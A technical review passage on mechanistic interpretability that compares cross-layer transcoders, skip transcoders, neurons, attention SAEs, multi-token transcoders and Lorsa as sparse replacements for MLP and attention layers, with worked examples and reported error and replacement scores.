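Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every output perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the model does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer and used eight in the first. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs where the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled the remaining inputs. The resulting graph therefore shows the inputs leading straight to the answer, although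 in the model the answer depends entirely on $e$ to $h$.

A simplified version of one CLT feature shows the incentive. The sum $a-b+c-d$ is 4 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 on the other fifteen, so a feature with a threshold of 3 is active only on this input. This one feature can write $e$ and $g$ to the first layer's output and $i$ to the second's. The two-step circuit needs three active features on the same input, one each for $e$, $g$ and $i$.

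The CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If each of the three values takes a vector of norm 1, three separate features have a total norm of 3, while the single feature has a norm of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 1.73$. In general, a feature that writes a vector of norm 1 to each of $N$ layers has a norm of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features have a total of $N$. The tanh in the penalty widens this gap: with its constant set to 4 and activations of 1, the penalty is 3.00 for the three features and 1.00 for the single one.

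A complete lookup table of this sort needs 12 features, with an average of 0.75 active per input, while the two-step circuit needs 5, with an average of 1.25 active. The loss penalizes active features but not dictionary size, so the table gets a lower penalty. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained had about two active features on average, so training didn't find the version with the lowest penalty, but the trained CLT still skipped the same step.

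The incentive also exists outside Anthropic's training setup. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses the same joined length in its penalty. The TopK version that Zhuo and colleagues trained has no penalty, but features with a greater joined length are more likely to be selected, so writing to more layers can even raise a feature's chance of selection.

### Does the missing step matter?

In the online discussion of the study, one reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original give different outputs, such as values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The simplified feature above does give wrong predictions. On the input (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), the original computes $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$. The feature's sum is 3.2, which is above its threshold, and if its output is scaled to be correct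 when the sum is 4, it returns $i = 0.8$.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that matching outputs would not be enough, because two models can both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another reader thought one layer could compute the whole function anyway. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to teach people how the original solved the task.

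An intervention avoids much of this disagreement. If we erase $e$ to $h$ before the second layer, the original model can no longer compute $i$, but the CLT's circuit predicts no change. Someone who cares only about predictions would count this prediction as wrong.

It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Sixteen inputs are easy to tabulate, but with ten pairs instead of two, a table would need 1,024 features for the "true" cases alone, while the original would need 21 neurons. The shortcut is therefore most plausible where a few combinations make up most of the data.

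It is also uncertain which part of the penalty causes the problem. Lange and colleagues suggested summing the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that writing to $N$ layers gives a penalty of $N$, but they hadn't tested it. A reader who tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may explain this, because once it has levelled off, a feature's penalty is about the same however many layers it writes to. Evidence from language models is still indirect. In their CLT for Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found more active features in the first layers than the error there would suggest, which they consider consistent with the account of Lange and colleagues.

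## How closely sparse layers stand in for the MLPs of language models

Researchers usually test replacements in full language models by comparing their activations and predictions with those of the original. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts.

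This CLT had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, measured as a normalised squared error much like FVU. It used 88 active features per token, or about five for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had nearly twice the error, at 21.7%. For both models, larger CLTs had lower error.

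The 50% agreement is for the 18-layer model. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) agreed with the original model more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features did. It also agreed more often than the original neurons did when their weak activations were set to zero.

### Why a small error changes so many predictions

As in the earlier FVU example, a squared error of 11.5% means an error vector about a third as long as the output it should match. One bad layer is also enough to change a prediction. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the top token, about half of the predictions would stay the same, since $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$. Real layers aren't independent, but the example shows that the whole replacement model can disagree with the original half the time even when each layer is a fairly good substitute on its own.

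The residual stream adds up both the outputs and the errors of all layers. If the outputs of different layers point in unrelated directions, and so do the errors, the total error stays at about a third of the MLPs' total contribution. In practice, the error grows because later layers react to the altered stream. A feature that narrowly misses its threshold writes nothing, so features in the next layer may miss theirs.

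The choice of prompts lowers the agreement further. Ameisen and colleagues used only predictions below 80% confidence, which are easier to overturn because the top logits tend to be closer together. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives 40% to its first choice and 30% to its second, their logits differ by only $\ln(40/30) \approx 0.29$, compared with 4.6 if the probabilities are 98% and 1%. Agreement on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens, would probably be higher than 50%.

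### Attribution graphs and path length

Attribution graphs are a milder test, because the local replacement model adds each layer's error back as a constant. One prompt Ameisen and colleagues used was "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders give almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured the CLT.

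Path length can explain most of the gap. On the Copenhagen analogy from the first section, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If 80% of the input at each step is free of error, the CLT's average path keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of its strength. At 78% per step, the per-layer path keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both values are close to the actual replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

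Shorter paths are an improvement only if the model itself takes equally few steps. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained on their two-layer model skipped the model's intermediate step, but it had no reconstruction error, so its graph would get a perfect replacement score.

A CLT also needs far more parameters per feature, because each feature has a separate decoder for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained with the same compute as per-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

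### The middle layers are the hardest to replace

Zhuo and colleagues compared the error of individual layers in four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. All four had 32,768 features per layer and differed mainly in how they chose which features to activate:

- Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer. (It is still a CLT, so its features write to later layers.)
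- Cross-Layer TopK, the method that the paper proposes, makes the features of all layers compete for 360 places per token. Layers that are hard to reconstruct can take more of them.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares the places across a whole batch of tokens during training. Afterwards it uses fixed thresholds, which turned out too high and left only 289 features active.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

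| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

With 10 features in every layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. It was still around 25% near the end of the model, then dropped below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK instead gave 12 to 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one to the last layer. Between layers 5 and 27, layers that were harder to reconstruct under the equal split tended to receive more features (r = 0.85).

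This lowered FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19, and raised it in each of the last nine layers, which had lost most of their features. The small gain is consistent with how slowly error falls with size. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU is roughly proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, and to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer. If these trends continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features or about 200 times as many active ones. The second option would mean about 2,000 active features per layer, so the layers would hardly be sparse.

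It isn't clear why the middle layers are so much harder to reconstruct. If a task depends mainly on them, the overall FVU understates how much of that task the CLT loses.

The completeness scores can be about 0.9 despite an FVU of 27% or more partly because the graph scores use absolute values. Suppose a feature receives +3 and −2 from two earlier features and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and half of that comes from the error node. But the absolute values add up to 6, and the error node contributes only 1, so 83% of the feature's input appears to be explained.

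### Transcoders, SAEs and the skip connection

Before CLTs, researchers debated the simpler question of whether transcoders were better than SAEs as stand-ins for an MLP. An SAE's task is easier in one respect, because it receives the true output that it has to reconstruct.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on several small models, along with a new variant that they call a skip transcoder. They then patched the trained layers into the models and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose. (They did not report plain transcoders for the three larger models.)

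| Model | Active features | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders did more damage than SAEs in both comparisons, while skip transcoders did less in all five. Oddly, the plain transcoder got worse with twice as many active features, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

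Transcoder features were easier to interpret than SAE features, with or without the skip connection. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers checked how well the description predicted which texts activate the feature. On Pythia 160M with 32 active features, accuracy was 70% for the SAE, 79% for the plain transcoder and 81% for the skip transcoder.

A skip transcoder adds one matrix to the usual equation:

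$$TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ acts on every token in the same way, regardless of which features are active, so it can reproduce any part of the MLP that behaves like a fixed linear map. Sparse features are bad at copying such a map. A feature's activation can't be negative, so copying one direction takes two features, as in $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and one of the two is active on nearly every token. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so copying a linear map on all of them would take about 2,304 active features. The transcoders in the table had 32 or 64 active features.

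This partly removes the limit described earlier, that a layer with 64 active features responds to at most 64 independent directions of change. But the added response to a given change is the same for every input. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can't pick out one particular person's name or one pair of digits by itself, because that requires a threshold.

The skip connection also makes part of the MLP's computation harder to interpret, because it has no features of its own to explain what that part does. It is linear, so researchers can still trace influence through it from one feature to another. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to work well for tracing circuits but hadn't tested this.

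### Do transcoders beat neurons?

More recent work examines whether transcoders are better than the neurons they replace. The answer depends on whether one measures reconstruction or predictions, and the two measures can give very different results.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 models had about the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. However, the residual stream SAEs raised the prediction loss more. They suggest this is likely because one MLP adds only a small part of the residual stream. If the MLP's output vector is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector, an error a third as long as that output changes the stream by only about 3%.

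FVU measures errors in every direction of the output, while KL divergence measures only how much those errors change the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP's output varies along two directions. The first accounts for 90% of the variance but no later layer uses it, and the second accounts for the other 10% and determines the next token. A replacement that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.10 but gets the predictions wrong, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.90 and a KL divergence of zero.

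Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than both kinds of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and changed nothing else. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. This step would stretch the pruned output back to about the length of the full one. The squared distance between two vectors of the same length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ is $2(1-c)\,r^2$, so if the average output is near zero, FVU exceeds 1 whenever $c$ is below 0.5.

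The trained linear map mentioned in the first section corrects the pruned output $y$ of each layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

The map brought the neurons' KL divergence below that of the transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and the other models tested. Because the map is the same for all tokens, one can fold it into the neurons' output weights. The result amounts to a transcoder that uses the model's own neurons as its encoder and has newly trained decoders.

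Adding a skip connection reduced the neurons' FVU but not KL. On Gemma 3 4B, it closed only part of the FVU gap between the neurons and the transcoders. Across their models, though, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the transcoders' FVU lies between that of corrected neurons without the skip connection and with it. Giving only the neurons a skip connection favours them, since one would probably lower the transcoders' FVU too.

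A similar problem affects the KL result. The researchers trained the correction on FVU and KL together for 10,000 steps, but they describe no such extra training for the transcoders. Training on KL can be a large advantage because it rewards whatever improves the final prediction. The map in a late layer could learn to compensate for errors from earlier layers. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same training.

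The experiment shows that a small number of neurons per token carries enough information to predict the model's output well. This weakens the argument that researchers need transcoders because neurons make poor replacements. It doesn't show that neurons would still outperform transcoders trained for the same goal.

Replacement scores are also mixed. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

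### Which computations the averages include

The scores for MLP replacements so far are averages over general text, and the graph scores leave out some computations almost entirely. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if it met four conditions:

- The model predicts the correct next token.
- This token makes up less than 1 in 10,000 tokens of the training text.
- It does not appear earlier in the prompt.
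- The model is less than about 82% sure of it.

The third condition excludes every case in which the model copies a name or phrase from earlier in the text, a task that depends heavily on attention. The second probably excludes most arithmetic, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits, and digits are far more common than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose rare, non-repeated tokens for their 30 prompts. This leaves mostly uncommon words that the context makes likely, such as "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically", an example from Ameisen and colleagues. A replacement score of 0.6 on such prompts therefore does not measure how well a CLT captures sums or copying.

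Measurements of FVU and KL cover more kinds of tokens but usually skip the start of a text. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations, and nearly all of these tokens were the first in their sequence. Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two positions.

Lieberum and colleagues broke down their results by type of text, though for SAEs rather than sparse replacement layers. The SAEs raised the prediction loss least on a collection of maths problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suggest that the maths problems are easy because they are formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

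Sums could still be harder than simple lookups, as expected, despite the good result on maths. The average includes the wording of each problem as well as the answer, so it can be good even if the SAEs reconstruct the digits that matter poorly. An SAE's task is also easier than a transcoder's here, because if the model has already computed a sum, the SAE only has to preserve the result, while a transcoder in the layer that does the addition has to produce it.

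Lieberum and colleagues also measured reconstruction error by position in the text, using SAEs from the middle of Gemma 2 9B. For MLP outputs, the error rose quickly from near zero, peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. For attention outputs, it rose for about 100 tokens and then levelled off. They speculate that MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases, which needs little context, whereas attention matters more when there is a long preceding text.

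Sparse replacement layers can fail almost completely on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in which some words had scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

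## Sparse replacements for attention layers

The replacement models in the last section kept the original attention layers, and their graphs don't show which heads carried the information. Researchers need smaller units to break attention down the way transcoders break down an MLP. Heads are the obvious candidates, since each has its own attention pattern.

Some heads have one clear function. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Many other heads have several unrelated functions. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one head that attends from the end of a year to its start (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776"), from the end of a long word to its start, and from one line break to the previous one. *Interpreting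 Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single function.

A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Researchers call both phenomena attention superposition, by analogy with feature superposition in MLPs. In a toy model built at Anthropic, two heads together implemented five separate attention behaviours.

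### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest approach keeps the attention layer and describes its output. Each head turns every token's vector into a shorter value vector, averages these using its attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Kissane and colleagues joined the averages from all heads in a layer into one long vector $z$ and trained an SAE to reconstruct it.

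On GPT-2 Small, the SAEs had 3 to 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. They recovered 76–99% of the prediction loss, where 0% means the model does as badly as if the layer's output were set to zero. An SAE on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2B recovered 75% with 90 active features. This measure is lenient. If setting the layer's output to zero raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, an SAE that raises it to 3.04 recovers 80%.

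Hundreds of the features are for induction, each on one particular token. For example, one is active when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. Others track the local context (the current sentence is a question) or the broad topic (the text is about pets).

The SAEs also settled what information some heads in GPT-2 Small pass on about the position of a repeated name, which earlier work had left open. For example, if a sentence introduces "John and Mary" and later breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". The SAE features suggested that the heads pass on whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues then tested this without SAEs, by replacing the outputs of two attention layers with those from other prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name when the other prompts had different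 names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", and 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

An SAE feature belongs to the whole layer, so it doesn't identify a head by itself. Kissane and colleagues could partly recover this information because their vector $z$ has one slice per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the part of feature $i$'s decoder that lies in the slice of head $k$, the head's share is

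$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

This share is fixed, but the heads that activate the feature can vary from prompt to prompt. One can compute each head's contribution on a given prompt afterward, because the feature's input is a sum over heads and over the tokens they attended to.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces what contributes to a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", features for opening brackets supplied 103% of its activation at "2" and 314% at "3". Negative contributions must offset the excess over 100% at "3", and the largest of these came from the closing bracket. Most of the positive contribution passed through a single attention head.

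The SAE can't show, even in principle, why a head attended to a token, because its input is the heads' outputs, which are computed after the heads have weighted the tokens. If a head gives "Rome" the same weight in two prompts for different reasons, and everything else is equal, the SAE receives the same vector and activates the same features. Explaining the weight requires analyzing the attention scores, which Ge and colleagues, and later Kamath and colleagues, traced back to pairs of features.

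At Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, added attention SAEs to attribution graphs built with CLTs. This showed at which layer and token each step of attention took place. They found it moderately useful but less so than they had expected, because the new features were often similar to those already in the graph or easy to guess from them. (They describe all their results on attention as preliminary.)

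### A wide layer with simple heads

Jermyn and colleagues had started with a more ambitious design, the attention replacement layer. This layer had many more heads than the original attention layer and was trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each head was meant to be one unit of explanation. Because the layer computed its own attention patterns, it could in principle be used to explain where the model attends as well as what information it moves.

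The difficulty is to make each head simple without breaking up behaviours that belong together. Consider a skip-trigram, a rule that makes one token more likely when another appeared earlier and a third is the current token. It needs one direction in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. Induction needs many of both, since it matches many possible tokens and copies many possible continuations. The researchers arrived at the penalty

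$$\big[L_{\text{nuc}}(W_{QK})\; L_{\text{nuc}}(W_{OV})\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

for each head, where the nuclear norm $L_{\text{nuc}}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to grow with the number of directions the matrix uses.

An example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose each direction adds 1 to the norm and $\beta$ is 0.75. Three independent skip-trigrams have a penalty of $(3 \times 3)^{0.75} \approx 5.2$ in one head but a total of only 3 in three separate heads, so splitting them lowers the penalty. An induction head that matches on three directions and copies three also has a penalty of 5.2. Splitting it into three heads that each copy one direction raises the total to $3 \times (3 \times 1)^{0.75} \approx 6.8$, because each head still needs the whole matching circuit.

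The team found replacement heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Training large numbers of heads efficiently was hard, and the team had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible loss functions and settings. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily. They set it aside and studied parts of the problem separately.

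### Multi-token transcoders

The most useful result was the multi-token transcoder, which reuses the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning its own. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads each token's vector at the input to the layer and computes feature activations there, as in an ordinary transcoder.
2. Each feature has a head-loading vector, with one number for each original head. The numbers mix the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, which carries its activation from earlier tokens to later ones.
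3. A decoder writes the feature's direction at the tokens where the activation arrives.

If $z_i^{(s)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $s$, $c_{i,h}$ its loading on head $h$, and $\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$ the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ in that head, the output at $t$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(t)} = \sum_i f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\sum_h c_{i,h}\, \alpha^{h}_{t,s}\Big)\, z_i^{(s)}$$

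Suppose a feature for "Rome" has an activation of 10 and a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads. If a later token attends to "Rome" with a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.5 in the other, that token receives an activation of 7. The sum over $h$ also includes an artificial head in which every token attends only to itself. This head lets the transcoder represent computation that stays on one token, and lets researchers train the transcoder to replace an attention layer and the following MLP together.

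Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on Anthropic's 18-layer research model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and often had nearly identical head loadings. Unlike attention SAEs, the method shows both the token a feature comes from and the token it goes to. However, it takes the attention patterns as given, so it too can't explain how the model computes them.

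To test for attention superposition, the team trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version needed 2–4 times the L0 to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

Some loss was inevitable, because the unrestricted version can represent everything that the restricted one can. Part of the gap may also come from training, since choosing one head per feature is harder than adjusting a mixture of heads. But the gap is large and the restricted version's features are worse, so many attention behaviours probably do span several heads. Jermyn and colleagues say the result moderately increased their confidence in this.

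To test whether one can find out what information moves without considering where it goes, they also trained an ordinary SAE and used its features, unchanged, in a single-head transcoder. This transcoder did slightly better than one whose features were trained for the purpose when very few features were active and the error was high, and equally well or substantially worse elsewhere. The SAE's features were often vague or had several meanings. They don't seem to be the best units for attention, even though they describe the layer's vectors well.

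### Attention features across layers

Attention behaviours may be spread over layers as well as heads. Jermyn and colleagues studied the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, chosen because they contained the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on each layer and a third on both layers together. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers.

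The joint SAE's lower L0 may only reflect redundancy in the residual stream. Value vectors are computed from the stream, which carries much of the same information at both depths. If it represents the token "Rome" at both layer 4 and layer 10, two separate SAEs each need a feature for it, while the joint SAE needs only one. That alone would halve the L0, whether or not heads in the two layers use "Rome" for the same purpose. The joint SAE would still be useful for shortening graphs, as CLTs do for MLPs.

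### Lorsa

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) returns to the idea of a wide replacement layer, with most of the design choices fixed in advance. Every head writes in a single direction, large groups of heads share a QK circuit, and only the most active heads contribute at each token. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a software guide from the research group at Fudan University in Shanghai that developed the method, gives the equations. If $X$ has one row for each token, and head $i$ belongs to group $g$, then

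$$A^{g} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(X W_q^{g})(X W_k^{g})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right), \qquad \tilde{z}^{\,i} = A^{g}\, X\, w_v^{i}, \qquad \hat{Y} = \sum_i z^{i}\,(w_o^{i})^{\top}$$

The first equation computes the group's attention pattern, using softmax to turn each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. In the second, head $i$ reads one number from every token along the direction $w_v^i$ and averages these numbers using those weights. At each token, Lorsa then keeps the $K$ largest results across all heads and sets the rest to zero, which gives $z^i$. Each remaining head writes its number along its own direction $w_o^i$.

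A Lorsa head is therefore strongly active only if its group attends to some token and that token contains what the head reads. For example, an induction head for "you" requires attention to a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and that token must be "you". A transcoder feature can't apply the first condition, because that requires comparing two tokens.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports Lorsa layers for every attention layer of two models, each trained on 800 million tokens:

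| Per attention layer | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Sharing QK circuits among Lorsa heads keeps the parameter count manageable. In Pythia, 64 heads share each QK circuit, which has two matrices with 64 columns each, so this averages two columns per head. Each head also has one vector for reading and one for writing, which brings its share of the parameters to four vectors.

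The researchers would have preferred QK circuits that also work along a single direction. But error rose sharply when the circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads, or when there were fewer circuits than original heads. Similarly, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single directions, but couldn't match the original patterns well with a small number of active pairs. Lorsa's output is therefore sparse, but its computation of where to attend is as dense as in the original model.

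### Lorsa's error and its unused heads

Lorsa had an FVU of 11.3% when its QK weights were trained from random initial values and 11.2% when they were trained from the original heads' weights. When the QK weights stayed fixed at their original values, so that each Lorsa head attended exactly as one original head does, FVU rose to 12.4%.

This looks much smaller than the 2–4 times higher L0 that Jermyn and colleagues found when they restricted features to one head. But sparse layers improve so slowly as more units are active that the two results may agree. If Lorsa followed the $k^{-0.13}$ trend that Zhuo and colleagues found for CLTs, it would need about 2.2 times as many active heads to get from 12.4% to 11.2% with no other changes. This is only a rough check, because the exponent comes from MLP replacements in a different model.

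Lorsa generally had a higher FVU than SAEs trained on the same attention layers. As with transcoders, the comparison favours the SAE, which receives the layer's actual output as input. More surprisingly, layers and tokens that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the other, and the two methods' error vectors often pointed in similar directions. Mistakes about where to attend can't explain this overlap, because the SAE doesn't have to compute attention. Some of Lorsa's error must therefore come from using only a few directions to describe each attention output.

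Both methods also left most of their features or heads unused. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect this to the shape of the data. They measured how many directions each layer's outputs effectively use:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the outputs as a share of the total. If the outputs vary equally in two directions, the effective rank is 2, and if the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, versus about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the prediction loss took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 95% for MLP outputs.

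A feature that starts in a random direction may therefore point mostly to where attention rarely writes, and never become active. Wang and colleagues started all features in the directions with the most variation and changed the optimiser to update only active features. In an SAE with a million features, these changes cut the share of unused features from 87% to less than 1%. Starting Lorsa in the same way, with QK weights copied from the original heads, also left fewer heads unused and lowered its error at the same sparsity. The researchers say they haven't established the cause, but many of Lorsa's unused heads clearly resulted from how it was trained rather than from a limit of its design.

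### Which known heads Lorsa recovers

On Pythia 160M, researchers found Lorsa versions of most well-known types of attention head, and these were often more specialised than the originals. For example, separate induction heads handle "you", surnames and abbreviations. Name movers copy a name from earlier in the text, successor heads continue a sequence such as a list of numbers, and copy suppression heads make a repeated name less likely. Other Lorsa heads are attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of its content. The later conference version also describes induction heads that work on characters inside a token.

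Some Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B are used for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the "=" token. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in a similar way. These heads supply the two numbers, but the addition must happen elsewhere. Other Lorsa heads in the same model have a long range and attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency.

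The results are weaker where heads have to work together. An induction head can find "Potter" only if an earlier head has marked that token as the one after "Harry". The researchers' first attempts to find such pairs of Lorsa heads failed, although they did trace an induction circuit in a two-layer model whose MLPs they had also replaced. Both Lorsa heads and SAE features were less interpretable in deeper layers. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, a language model's explanations scored higher for Lorsa heads than for SAE features in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15.

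The researchers found these heads by searching for units that affect a chosen task. This shows that Lorsa has an induction head for "you", but not how much of the model's induction Lorsa reproduces. To measure that, one would have to keep only the Lorsa heads for a task and test how well the model still performs the task.

Lorsa also provides a second test of attention superposition, which found it to be common in Pythia but far from universal. For each Lorsa head, the researchers counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of its output. In the appendix's detailed count, one original head was enough for half of the Lorsa heads, a quarter required two, and the rest required three or more. The main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25% rather than half. The "you" head, for instance, draws almost equally on two original induction heads.

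### Does one direction per head suit copying?

A head that writes in one direction can represent a skip-trigram exactly. Copying is harder to represent, because an original induction head can move many different tokens with the same OV matrix. Each Lorsa head carries only one number, so Lorsa has to split the copying among several heads. Jermyn and colleagues' replacement layer would penalize this split, because its penalty is designed to keep a behaviour that uses one matching circuit in one head.

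Shared QK circuits make up for much of this. In Pythia, 64 Lorsa heads with the same attention pattern amount to one ordinary head with a 64-dimensional output, except that only a few of the dimensions can be active at once. This restriction has little effect if copying a token requires only a few dimensions. If it requires all 64, it uses all the active heads allowed at that token and leaves none for other behaviours.

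Evidence from Anthropic suggests that no single unit width, whether one dimension or more, would suit every behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features of their multi-token transcoders by head loading, because features with the same attention pattern may be parts of one wider unit. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but group sizes followed a smooth power law regardless of how many groups they requested. An SAE trained on value vectors from two layers gave the same result. This evidence is indirect, because unrelated features that use the same head also end up in the same group.

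Lorsa's choice is likely to be most limiting for unusual text. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 heads to cover everything attention does in that layer, so most tokens can't have their own copying head, though common words and names can. An original induction head can repeat a random string that wasn't in its training data, whereas Lorsa would have to piece together each token from heads trained on other tokens. Comparing the two on random strings would test this directly. Jermyn and colleagues suggest a different remedy, multi-token transcoders whose features have a range of widths, but they had not yet trained any.

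## Where error builds up when attention and MLPs are both replaced

A complete replacement model puts a transcoder in place of every MLP and a Lorsa layer in place of every attention layer. It can show which small heads moved information and why they attended where they did, which replacing only the MLPs can't. But it also adds a second source of error in every layer. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, attention adds no error of its own, because the frozen attention patterns carry features from token to token exactly. When Lorsa replaces attention, whatever it fails to reconstruct becomes another error node at each token and layer.

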